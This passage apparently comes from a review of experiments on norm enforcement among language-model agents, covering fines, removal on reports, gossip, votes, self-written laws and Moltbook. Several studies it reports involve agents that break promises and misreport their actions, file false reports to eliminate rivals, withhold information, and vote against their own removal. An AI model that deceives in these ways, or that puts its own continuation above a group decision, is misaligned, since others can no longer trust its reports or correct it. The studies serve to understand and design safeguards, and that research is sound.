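Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, published in November, tested fines on a 2026 model, Grok 4.20. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town in which an earlier Grok model had become very violent. Ten agents each take one turn per simulated hour and choose among 39 actions, four of them crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Crimes bring Influence, a score that raises an agent's wages, and a proven report takes Influence away. The researchers compared four versions of the town, with five runs of three simulated days each:

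| Version | All crimes | Crimes by all agents except Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Fines, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Fines, with proof from a tamper-proof record | 260 | 9 |
| The system refuses criminal actions | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile tells it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as further conflict rather than as a loss. In a follow-up study that made reporting easier, Anchor received 54 of the 57 fines. The median time between a fine and the same agent's next crime was one hour, or one turn.

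Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them, but by their own estimate crime was still profitable. An intimidation, the most common crime, earned 80 points of Influence, and a fine took away 210. Fines would therefore have had to follow at least 38% of crimes to make crime unprofitable, and Anchor was fined for 23%. An agent that cared only about Influence could have behaved the same way.

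The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when there were fines, even though they rarely received one. They may have learned from what happened to Anchor. They may also have responded to their prompts, which told them how enforcement worked and, in the version with the tamper-proof record, that a reported crime was always proven. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the proof from the effect of announcing it. If the announcement made the difference, a message about the consequences did more than the fines themselves.

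Agents that reported crimes also put themselves at risk. After proven reports in the main study, the offenders committed 61 further crimes against the agents that had reported them. An agent that benefits from a safe town therefore has a reason to let others do the reporting, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

A system that refused the criminal actions stopped all crime because it did not depend on how the agents reacted. The researchers designed this system, so they have an interest in the result, but they registered their predictions in advance and published their data. They also cite a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions.

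### Removing violators on other agents' reports

If a fine does not change an agent's behavior, the group can remove the agent instead, which does not require it to learn anything. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested removal in three settings. Agents advertised products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had written rules, and any agent could report another for breaking them. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

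Half the agents were likely to break the rules because they had been either trained on harmful material from unrelated fields, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, or instructed to win at any cost. In the simplest version, a single report was enough to remove an agent. Violators reported honest competitors, and in the advertising and chatbot settings honest agents disappeared almost as fast as the violators with the harmful training. Those violators had not been trained to report honest agents. In the lake setting, where overfishing hurts everyone, most of their reports were accurate.

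An agent gives up little by filing a report and gains when a rival disappears, so groups are likely to get too many reports. With costly punishment, the problem is that agents punish too little.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four safeguards in twelve combinations of setting and type of violator. The scores show how well each version removed violators rather than honest agents, and 1 is what random removal would achieve:

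| What happens after a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The target leaves at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small language model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| The same check, and a false reporter leaves | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| The check starts once enough trusted agents have reported the target | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| As above, but trust falls faster with each false report | 1.77 | 4.47 |

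In the version with trust, each reporter has a score:

trust = (2 + confirmed reports) ÷ (3 + confirmed reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a trust of 2/3, which is enough to trigger a check on its own. Under the simple formula, an agent that files as many false reports as true ones keeps a trust of about one half, so it can continue indefinitely. In the last version, the first false report counts as *k* false reports, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k* and so on. With *k* = 3, an agent with six true and six false reports has a trust of 0.11, compared with 0.53 under the simple formula.

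Removing false reporters worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The version with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, which makes it the safest choice when the type of violator is unknown, although its highest score was below those of the other three safeguards. The safeguards also give agents a way to discount signals from a source that has been wrong before, which the simulated pandemic lacked.

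These scores measure whom the group removes. They do not show whether the remaining agents behaved better because they feared removal.

### Familiar games and borrowed stakes

A language model may play a public goods game from memory rather than respond to what happens in the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompt even names the game. Teo thinks models pick a way of playing that fits the type of game and then stick to it. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But its contribution hardly changed when the prompt announced the final round, whereas people usually give less at the end. When asked how much it would give if the others gave a stated amount, the model adjusted its answer about as much as people do, but across ten rounds of play it responded to others much less than people do.

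Memory of published findings does not fully explain the results, however. Teo's models did not reproduce the best-known finding about this game, that punishment raises contributions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story for one cooperative and one uncooperative model, both largely kept their earlier behaviour.

Some models also fail to cooperate when there is no dilemma. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten agents who each held information that the others needed and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Sharing was free. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the program answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so its agents could do the task but had been withholding information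 with nothing to gain from it. A small bonus for sharing, a positive material sanction, improved cooperation in models that withheld information.

A harder objection is that the agents may have no stake of their own. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that a norm requires something its followers care about, at least in the sense that they change their behaviour when it is threatened. They say that researchers who experiment with language models usually write this stake into the agents. Anchor wanted conflict because that was written into its profile. Teo's neutral prompts and those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues have the opposite weakness, since they set no goal. An agent with no instruction to collect tokens may have no reason to mind losing three.

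Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm in any group of agents. First, members must come to behave alike. Second, the pattern should disappear when members can no longer reward or punish one another, unless it persists from earlier enforcement. Third, similar groups must be able to settle on different patterns.

It is hard to say that the experiments with fines pass the second test. Teo's agents contributed more without punishment, so punishment did not keep contributions up. Total crime in the simulated town was lower without fines, although the nine agents other than Anchor committed more crime. On the third test, Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' runs ended with different mixes of strategies, but moralists and punishers both order the cheap meal, so the groups did not settle on different ways of dining.

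Anagnou and Salge describe a case with more variety, a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues that used reinforcement learners rather than language models. These pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on many different prices. The researchers supplied the stake in this study too, but it was profit that the programs learned from, and no prompt told them to punish.

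## Talk, votes and gossip among language-model agents

Students in Valencia who could only fine one another lost money, while those who could also send messages rarely had to fine anyone. Language-model agents can write to one another as easily as they can pick a number, and researchers have given them channels that range from a single word to a code of laws. Sending a message doesn't reduce an agent's payoff in these studies, but they differ in whether an agent has a reason to lie and whether the others can do anything about it.

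### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt, each running on a different model. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If any agent hunts a hare instead, it gets 3 points and those hunting the stag get nothing. Without communication, the agents never cooperated. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7%.

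In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were the word "stag". Some agents sent "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which worked less well because they did not name either of the two actions.

Hunting the stag earns an agent more on average if the chance that all three others will join in is above 30%, because a stag is worth 10 points and a hare a certain 3. A word can easily raise an agent's confidence above that threshold because a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt the stag. The word announces an intention but imposes no obligation, so these agents reached something closer to a convention than to a norm.

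Similar agents depended less on talk to cooperate. In groups of two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, the cooperation rate was 52.2% without talk and 100% with it.

### Higher contributions, lower earnings

A public goods game does give agents a reason to lie. Madmoun and Lahlou had the same four models play one for ten rounds with 20 tokens per round. Players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player in one version and a full token in the other.

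| Return per token | Communication | Contributions | Total earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 48% | 184.4 |
| 0.4 | One word | 71% | 127.5 |
| 1.0 | None | 55% | 457.9 |
| 1.0 | One word | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower return, talk raised contributions by about half but cut earnings by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled that they intended to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. In this version, a player gains by persuading others to give while keeping its own tokens, and disappointed givers can respond with fines.

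Over ten rounds, contributions of 48% in the silent groups would earn each player about 258 tokens before punishment, and contributions of 71% in the groups that talked would earn about 285. Players in the groups that talked ended with 127.5 tokens, so each must have lost about 158 to punishment, compared with 73 in the silent groups. If nobody had contributed or punished, everyone would have earned 200.

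The higher return removes the dilemma. A player who gives a token gets it back, and each of the other three players gains one too, so nobody profits from breaking a promise. As in the stag hunt, one word was enough for the group to settle on the best outcome.

The totals are inconsistent, however. At the higher return, full contributions pay 800 tokens over ten rounds, and the 480 total is exactly what six rounds pay. The silent groups must have played more than six rounds, because six rounds at 55% contributions pay at most 318 tokens. The groups that could talk may therefore have played six rounds and the silent groups ten. If the same was true at the lower return, the talking groups earned about 21 tokens per round and the silent groups about 18, and both lost about 7 per round to punishment. Talk would then have raised earnings, and the reported drop would come from a shorter game. But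 Madmoun and Lahlou report ten rounds, so the rise in contributions is the safer finding.

The same study shows that text can also discourage cooperation. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, summarised the results of earlier short games as strategic lessons, which were added to the agents' prompts. Many of the lessons concluded that defecting from the start was rational. In the game with punishment, agents that received the lessons earned 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for agents without lessons and 251.1 for agents that got only neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully. The lessons made no moral appeal, but they changed what an agent expected of the others, which in Bicchieri's account is enough to weaken a norm.

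### Promises that agents break

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies what happens when agents can't always rely on each other's messages. Its agents run on the model Gemma-3-12B, and each has one of three hidden personalities. Neutral agents maximise their payoff, benevolent agents avoid exploiting others, and deceptive agents have instructions to mislead. In each of 30 rounds, every agent chooses an action and then sends one sentence, which the others read before the next round.

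The first game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the program reverses one action in ten at random, so a player that sees a defection cannot tell whether its partner meant it. Without messages, neutral agents retaliated, lost coordination and often ended up defecting permanently. With messages, an agent could explain an accident and say that it wanted to keep cooperating, and the probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9% to 22%.

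Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. They gained little from this, because a partner who noticed the lies could stop cooperating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated how the three types would spread if agents that earned more multiplied, as in the evolutionary models. Without messages, a population of deceivers could resist newcomers in 26% of the resampled calculations, but with messages, deceivers died out.

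In the second game, four agents share an apple orchard. Each round, an agent either harvests, splitting the apples with the other harvesters, or cleans, which earns it nothing. Pollution grows by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners per round keep it level. Here lying paid very well:

| Group | Messages | Deceiver's payoff per round | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
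| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One deceptive, three benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver claimed to be cleaning. The others cleaned more often when there were messages, which left more apples for the deceiver. They could have stopped cleaning, but they would have lost their own apples too, because a clean orchard benefits everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player can stop cooperating with one liar without hurting anyone else.

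Messages also did some harm among honest agents. When a benevolent agent joined three neutral ones, the group's total payoff fell from 9.38 to 8.38 per round, because the agents coordinated on too much cleaning and left apples on the trees.

The deceivers lied because their prompt told them to. Neutral agents, which had no such instruction, seldom lied in either game. In the orchard game, they never pledged to clean in rounds when they harvested, but 11% of their messages in those rounds falsely described the harvest as cleaning.

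### Gossip about strangers

An agent that meets each partner only once cannot retaliate against a cheat, but gossip can warn the cheat's next partner. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the donation game. Each round, the program randomly pairs agents that have not met before, and one can give up an amount *c* so that its partner receives a larger amount *b*. Agents take turns giving and receiving. Afterwards, the recipient can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, including praise, neutral comment and criticism.

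Suppose that everyone helps only those who have never refused to help. Helping costs *c* now and secures *b* in the next round, when the agent is on the receiving end. If an agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff today, helping is worthwhile when:

γ × b ≥ c

If a gift costs 1 point and is worth 5 to the recipient, γ only has to be 0.2 or more. The argument fails without gossip, because nobody knows who has refused. It also fails in a game with a known last round. The last donor has nothing to gain by helping, so the donor before it cannot count on a reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

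All the agents had instructions to pursue their own interest. The table gives the share of cooperative choices when the prompt described the game as endless:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
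| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The order of the last three models is uncertain because each figure averages five runs that varied widely. The reported scores also imply that each agent had only four chances to give in a game, although the prompt described the game as endless.

In games with a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models went on cooperating. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to what they gain from cooperating, rather than less cooperative by nature, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results might suggest. When a donor refused to help, the reasoning models mostly criticised it in their gossip, whereas chat models mainly posted neutral comments.

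Zhu and colleagues came close to testing hints when they let recipients post only a 1 or a 0 instead of written messages. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive, several models did worse than with written gossip. A 0 does not show whether the donor refused a good partner or a known cheat, so other agents may shun a donor for refusing a cheat.

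Gossip also withstood some abuse. The other agents gradually stopped helping a silent agent that always refused to give. With most models, two agents that never gave but praised each other and slandered everyone else still earned less than the others, because the others compared the gossip with their own experience.

Agents in this game impose a material sanction on a cheat by refusing to help. Unlike imposing a fine, refusing leaves the enforcer with more money, because it keeps *c*. The second-order free-rider problem is therefore much weaker than in games with costly punishment. Agents learn from gossip whom to refuse.

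### Gossip, ostracism and the human original

Groups can also vote to exclude a free rider. In a 2014 experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, people played a public goods game in groups of four that changed every round. In one condition, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes, and anyone who received two or more votes sat out the round and earned nothing. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o agents.

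The agents were built in stages. In every version discussed below, the agent had an assigned personality and considered what its partners were like and how they might respond. In one version the agent was also asked which strategy would maximise long-term earnings, and in another it was asked how it felt.

| Result among people | Basic version | With strategy | With emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip raises contributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
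| Gossip with ostracism raises contributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ostracism raises them further than gossip alone | No | Yes | No, the reverse |
| Contributions rise over time with ostracism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributions fall over time with gossip alone | No, they rise | No, they stay level | No, they rise |
| Contributions fall over time with neither | No | Yes | No, they rise |

Agents that were not asked the strategic question kept cooperating even when they could have exploited the others, so there was little exploitation for ostracism to prevent. A threat affects only an agent that notices it would gain by misbehaving. Asking the agents about their feelings did not make their behavior more like people's. This doesn't test emotional signals, because the agents never shared those feelings with each other.

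Cross and colleagues added parts until the results matched, so the match is partly due to fitting. GPT-4o may also have read about the original experiment in training. A new condition, in which agents could openly discuss the game before each round as well as gossip and ostracize, avoids both problems. Adding discussion raised average contributions from 35.8 to 38.2, apparently out of a possible 40 for the group. The gain was largest in the first round, before any agent had a reputation to gossip about. No one has yet run this condition with people.

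The same paper suggests that punishers can also recover their losses by earning trust. An agent watched one player share nothing with another and could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. In the next stage, other agents entrusted punishers with 50% of their money and non-punishers with 41%. The extra trust was justified, since punishers returned 55% of what they received and non-punishers 45%. When agents knew that nobody would learn of their decision, the share who punished fell from 65% to 49%, so about a quarter of the punishing seems to depend on reputation.

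### Voting on how much to fish

With gossip, each agent judges by its own idea of good conduct, but a vote can give all agents a shared standard. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates ten villagers fishing in a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the catch grows with both the effort and the number of fish left. Villagers must eat a fixed amount per day and die if their savings fall below zero. The prompt doesn't explain how effort affects the stock, so the villagers have to work it out from experience.

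Every round, each agent may give up some of its own resources to punish another. It then revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the village. The agents vote, and the winning text goes word for word into everyone's prompt for the next round. A run's survival time is the number of rounds until the stock collapses or the first villager starves, up to a limit of 50.

Gupta and colleagues switched off voting, imitation or both. Imitation here means that agents see how others fared and can copy the successful ones.

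| Version | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Neither voting nor imitation | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure is an inference. The paper compares the reduced versions with an average of 20.98, and the sample sizes in its tests show that this average covers all four versions, so the full system must have survived about 23 rounds. Groups that started out selfish and could vote but not imitate lasted 38.2 rounds, so adding imitation to voting seems to have done harm. In initially selfish groups, the agent with the most fish is often the one emptying the lake, so copying it spreads overfishing.

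Gupta and colleagues varied only voting and imitation, so agents could punish in all four versions. The table therefore shows what a vote adds to optional punishment, not whether a vote can replace it. The paper does not analyse how often the agents punished.

The only runs without punishment used rule-based agents. These agents punished anyone who caught more than the median of the group's proposed limits, until the program disabled punishment at step 15. Cooperation then collapsed, and the stock ran down faster than in runs where punishment stayed on. These agents lost nothing by punishing, which made them more willing to do it than most. It is unknown whether language-model agents would also stop keeping a voted rule once nobody could punish them.

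The gain from voting came almost entirely from models that used it to correct their fishing rules. In a well-stocked lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents both first proposed that everyone fish at full effort. DeepSeek-R1 agents had cut the limit to 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o agents took until round 30. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups survived 16.7 rounds on average and groups of the other two models 32.3. Some altruistic groups fished too little and starved even though the lake was full of fish.

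### Laws that the agents write themselves

Gupta and colleagues' villagers could ignore the policy they had voted for, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) makes the rules binding. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and any of them can propose a law as a short computer program. The software tests the law on a copy of the game, shows the voters its effects, and enforces it in every later round if a majority approves it. A law can cap catches, fine members, move savings or remove someone from the group.

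Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, which makes 35 for the group. As in the earlier example of a lake, a full stock can supply half the lake's capacity every round. Rehm ran three versions, each with eight models and five runs per model:

| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant (capacity 100) | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
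| Shrinking to 56 | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

A group survives if it lasts all 12 rounds without anyone starving. An agent the group has removed by law does not count as starved. The benefit in the abundant lake is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the six tests Rehm made.

The smallest lake can feed exactly four agents, so unless the group has savings, someone has to leave or someone will starve. The agents drafted laws to remove members but rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals would have removed a member named in the preview, and 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. Self-interest explains part of the refusal. Agents often wrote a general rule for removal and then learned from the preview whom it would affect. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the bill would remove another agent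 and 3% of the time when the bill would remove Qwen itself.

Two changes raised survival in the smallest lake to 27.5%. One gave the agents extended reasoning, after which they passed more removals. The other gave the group a treasury of 100 units. The shortfall at the end was 7 units per round, so the treasury could cover it for 14 rounds. The agents mostly shared out this reserve instead of exiling anyone. Survival reached only 15% when a single agent could enact laws without a vote.

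Votes on a removal depended more on how the ballot presented it than on its content. Rehm took one law from a run and varied only the timing of the removal. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in some later crisis. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

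Rehm also tested normative messages from the experimenter by adding a single sentence to the ballot. In the smallest lake, 34% of agents accepted their own removal when the ballot had no added sentence. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and advice to follow their own interest cut it to 2.5%. The appeal to duty hardly made them more willing to remove others. Telling agents that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, nearly three times the reduction from telling them that the peer would die.

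The messages in these tests had a very large effect on votes, but the communal appeal made almost no difference in the abundant lake, where removing someone would not have saved anyone else.

### Rebukes on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, agents post, comment and vote outside any game designed by a researcher. Many give one another instructions, which can be dangerous because the recipients may be able to carry them out. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as action-inducing if it contained a listed word or phrase such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did.

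Those posts drew a larger share of warning or discouraging replies, with words like "unsafe" or "don't do this", than other posts did. Insults were rare in both groups, and most replies were neutral. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents selectively enforcing norms without human moderators.

This conclusion is tentative because it relies on word lists. A post that says "we should use more poetry" counts as action-inducing, and the score does not measure danger. Posts about running software may attract words like "risky" simply because of their subject. The data also do not show whether any agent followed an instruction or changed its behavior after receiving a warning.

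Other research on the site gives mixed evidence about whether agents respond to one another at all. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports "interaction without influence". The study compared each agent's next ten posts with its most and least popular recent ones. If agents learned from votes, their new posts should have moved closer in meaning to the popular ones. The average shift was zero, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Agents that commented on a post did not write more like it afterwards either.

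Neither test tracks agents after they are rebuked. The first concerns votes, and the second looks at the agent that wrote the comment rather than the one that received it. Both also measure the overall meaning of posts, so an agent that kept writing about the same software but stopped recommending a dangerous command would seem unchanged.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did report some response to approval in a larger dataset of 148,000 agents and a million posts. Popular agents wrote more of their posts after their most upvoted one than before it, and the later posts strayed further from the interests in their profiles. But an agent whose most upvoted post came early would show the first pattern even if it ignored votes. The second may reflect the passage of time, since agents' posts moved steadily away from their profiles over their first week anyway.

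Replies may have a more immediate effect within a conversation. Feng and colleagues report that individual agents tended to disengage when they met hostility, but an early hostile comment made further conflict in the same thread more likely.

Feng and colleagues also describe an open breach of community norms, in which agents flooded Moltbook with automated posts for trading a token. These made up 57% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February 2026. Agents in communities devoted to other subjects wrote 886 posts about the flood, 305 of them complaints. Some came from communities the spam had never reached, which suggests that the agents shared an expectation about what belongs on the site.

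There was about one complaint for every 2,000 spam posts. The spam declined after its peak, but nothing in the data links the decline to the complaints. The spammers may not have read them, since about two thirds of all posts on the site received no comments and only 0.5% of comments were part of a conversation that went beyond a first reply.

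## Design choices that change the ranking

Complaints on Moltbook imposed no penalty on spammers, and fines in the simulated town were too rare to make crime unprofitable. A simple calculation gives how large and how certain a penalty must be to deter, and explains why enforcement that deters in one design wastes resources in another.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the four-player public goods game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 tokens per round compared with giving them. A punishment point takes 3 tokens from that player and 1 from the punisher, so four points cancel the gain if punishment is certain. If it is uncertain, each punishment has to be larger:

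points needed = 12 ÷ (3 × probability of punishment)

| Share of violations that others punish | Points needed | Tokens destroyed per punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 8 | 32 |
| 38% | 10.5 | 42 |
| 25% | 16 | 64 |

The 38% rate is an assumption taken from the simulated pandemic. At that rate, a single punisher could not deter Ben, because Andrighetto and colleagues let each student assign at most 10 points to another.

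The average loss per violation is 16 tokens in every row, so the total loss from enforcement depends on how many violations still occur. Full cooperation creates 48 tokens per round and each point destroys 4, so 12 points cancel that gain. If two players contribute nothing and each receives four points, the group ends up 8 tokens poorer than if nobody had contributed.

When observers make mistakes, deterrence requires more punishment. Observers in the pandemic would have quarantined 38% of the mildly ill agents they met, but also 13% of the healthy ones. An agent's incentive to comply comes only from the difference of 25 percentage points, so at these rates deterrence in the four-player game would take 16 punishment points. Even if everyone contributed everything, wrongful punishments would destroy about 33 of the 48 tokens, while mistaken reproaches would destroy none.

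### Threats and bluffs

A threat can deter without these losses as long as the target believes it. If Ana threatens Ben with 10 points, he stands to lose 30 tokens, so he gains by complying if he thinks she is more than 40% likely to carry out the threat. If he complies, nobody withholds or punishes, and the group keeps all 48 tokens.

Suppose Ben estimates the chance that Ana will carry out a threat by counting how often she has done so, starting as if she had carried out four of five earlier threats. His estimate starts at 80% and drops each time he withholds and she does nothing, to 67%, 57%, 50%, 44% and 40%. After the sixth time it is 36%, and withholding becomes his better choice. If Ana then carried out one threat, his estimate would go back up to 42%, but that would destroy 40 tokens.

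The Valencia groups that could only send messages had a similar decline, but threats can explain only part of it, because students appealed to the common benefit more often than they made threats. In the simulated pandemic, Tzeng and colleagues set the weight of a message by hand, so a threat never loses its effect.

### Where to press hardest

A group with a limited willingness to punish can concentrate its punishment where most people already cooperate or where few do. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) compared the two in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*. Their players live on a grid, play public goods games in overlapping groups of five, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Conventional punishers fine each defector in the group β and pay γ per fine. Responsive punishers double both amounts, in one version only where at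 least half the group cooperates and in the other only where less than half does.

With γ at 0.4, defectors stopped dominating at a fine of about 0.46 when responsive punishers punished harder in cooperative groups, and at about 0.54 when they punished harder in uncooperative groups. At a fine of 0.5, the first version ended with no defectors and the second with only defectors.

The payoffs explain why. If all punishers in a group act alike, then:

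punisher's lead over a defector = k × (β × number of punishers − γ × number of defectors) − 1

Here k is 2 where punishers double their efforts and 1 elsewhere, and the final 1 is the contribution that the defector kept. At a fine of 0.46, this gives:

| Group of five | Lead with the normal fine | Lead with the doubled fine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 punishers, 1 plain cooperator, 1 defector | −0.02 | +0.96 |
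| 1 punisher, 4 defectors | −2.14 | −3.28 |

Doubling the fine helps punishers where they outnumber defectors, but elsewhere it makes them fall further behind and lose neighbours who might have copied them.

The ranking held across grid sizes, levels of randomness in copying, and starting layouts, although the second threshold fell to 0.51 when the players started in uniform blocks. The choice of rule mattered much less when cooperation was more productive. With a multiplier of 4 instead of 2.5, and a higher cost of punishing, about half the players defected under either rule.

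The 15% difference that Lee and colleagues present as a saving over uniform punishment comes from comparing the two responsive designs. The comparison with uniform punishment is indirect, because conventional punishers did most of the punishing in the second version. A lower base fine also does not prove lower spending, since a responsive punisher in a cooperative group takes 0.92 and pays 0.8.

Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, studied punishment that strengthens as defection spreads, in a population without neighbourhoods where nobody pays to enforce. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points and costs the cooperator 0.6. In their main example, punishment grows while fewer than half the population cooperate and fades once more than half do. The exploited cooperator receives a share of what the defector loses:

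- With a share of 0.2, cooperation died out although punishment was at full strength.
- With a share of 0.4, cooperation and punishment rose and fell in cycles.
- With a share of 0.8, half the population cooperated.

Compensation matters because a lone cooperator among defectors loses 0.6 points per meeting. With punishment at full strength, a share of 0.2 returns only 0.4 points, while a share of 0.4 returns 0.8. None of the three cases led to full cooperation, because punishment faded whenever cooperation did well. Villatoro and colleagues' adjustable fines produced a similar cycle when used without a message.

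### How hard to punish, and whom

A punisher can also adjust punishment to the offence and to the offender's response. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents reinforcement-learning agents that do both. Each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. If the other agent takes such an action, a formula sets a fine in proportion to the action's severity. The agent becomes less likely to punish if earlier punishments did not reduce the offender's defections.

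Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games. In the coin game, taking the other agent's coins hurts it. In the snowdrift game, one agent clears snow for everybody. The third game is a stag hunt, and in the fourth, some agents can pick forbidden berries that spoil the rest. The seven comparison methods were:

- ordinary independent learners
- three methods that anticipate other agents' learning, reward influence over them or mix agents' rewards
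- two methods that pay a bonus for punishing
- one method with a separate network that chooses whom to punish

The adaptive method did best in all four games. With one of the bonus methods, both agents in the coin game learned to punish every action and collected no coins. But a bonus raised earnings in Vinitsky and colleagues' games.

Removing parts of the method showed which of them mattered:

| Version | Coin game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Berries |
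|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.63 | 119.62 | 18.96 | 439.28 |
| Always punishes detected defections | 24.62 | 119.46 | 18.96 | 438.76 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.80 | 0.01 | 60.65 |

Nearly all the improvement came from knowing what to punish. Adapting the probability of punishing changed the scores by less than 0.2%, because the other agents soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It helped only against opponents that never learn, where the agent gradually stopped punishing. Such an agent would have saved effort on Anchor, the agent behind most crimes in the simulated town, but would also have let it keep committing them. No version combined the trained predictor with a fixed fine, so the results don't show what proportional fines add.

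The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. A formula decides when the adaptive agents punish, so they cannot leave punishment to others, whereas ordinary learners with a punishment action have to learn that punishing lowers their reward now but raises it later. The scores count only the payoffs from the games, without subtracting fines or the cost of imposing them.

In a simpler test by Tang and colleagues, five players each hold 1 token, and the program triples the pot and shares it equally, so a player who withholds the token gains 0.4. If all four other players fine the withholder, a fine above 0.1 from each should deter withholding. In training, agents cooperated fully regardless of what punishing cost only when the fine was at least 0.3. A fine of 0.2 worked only if the punisher paid 0.4 or less. Agents that learn by trial and error may therefore need a fine two to three times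 as large as one that deters a player who calculates perfectly.

In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, cooperation was highest when an institution paid punishers. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found the opposite effect among people. When third parties profited from punishing, their targets contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that payment obscures what a punishment communicates about the punisher's motives and the group's norms. Agents in Nguyen and colleagues' model cannot consider why someone punished them, so payment does not have this drawback there. Groups in the experiment did not notice the problem and went on to reward severe punishment, which reduced their own welfare.

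### What others can see

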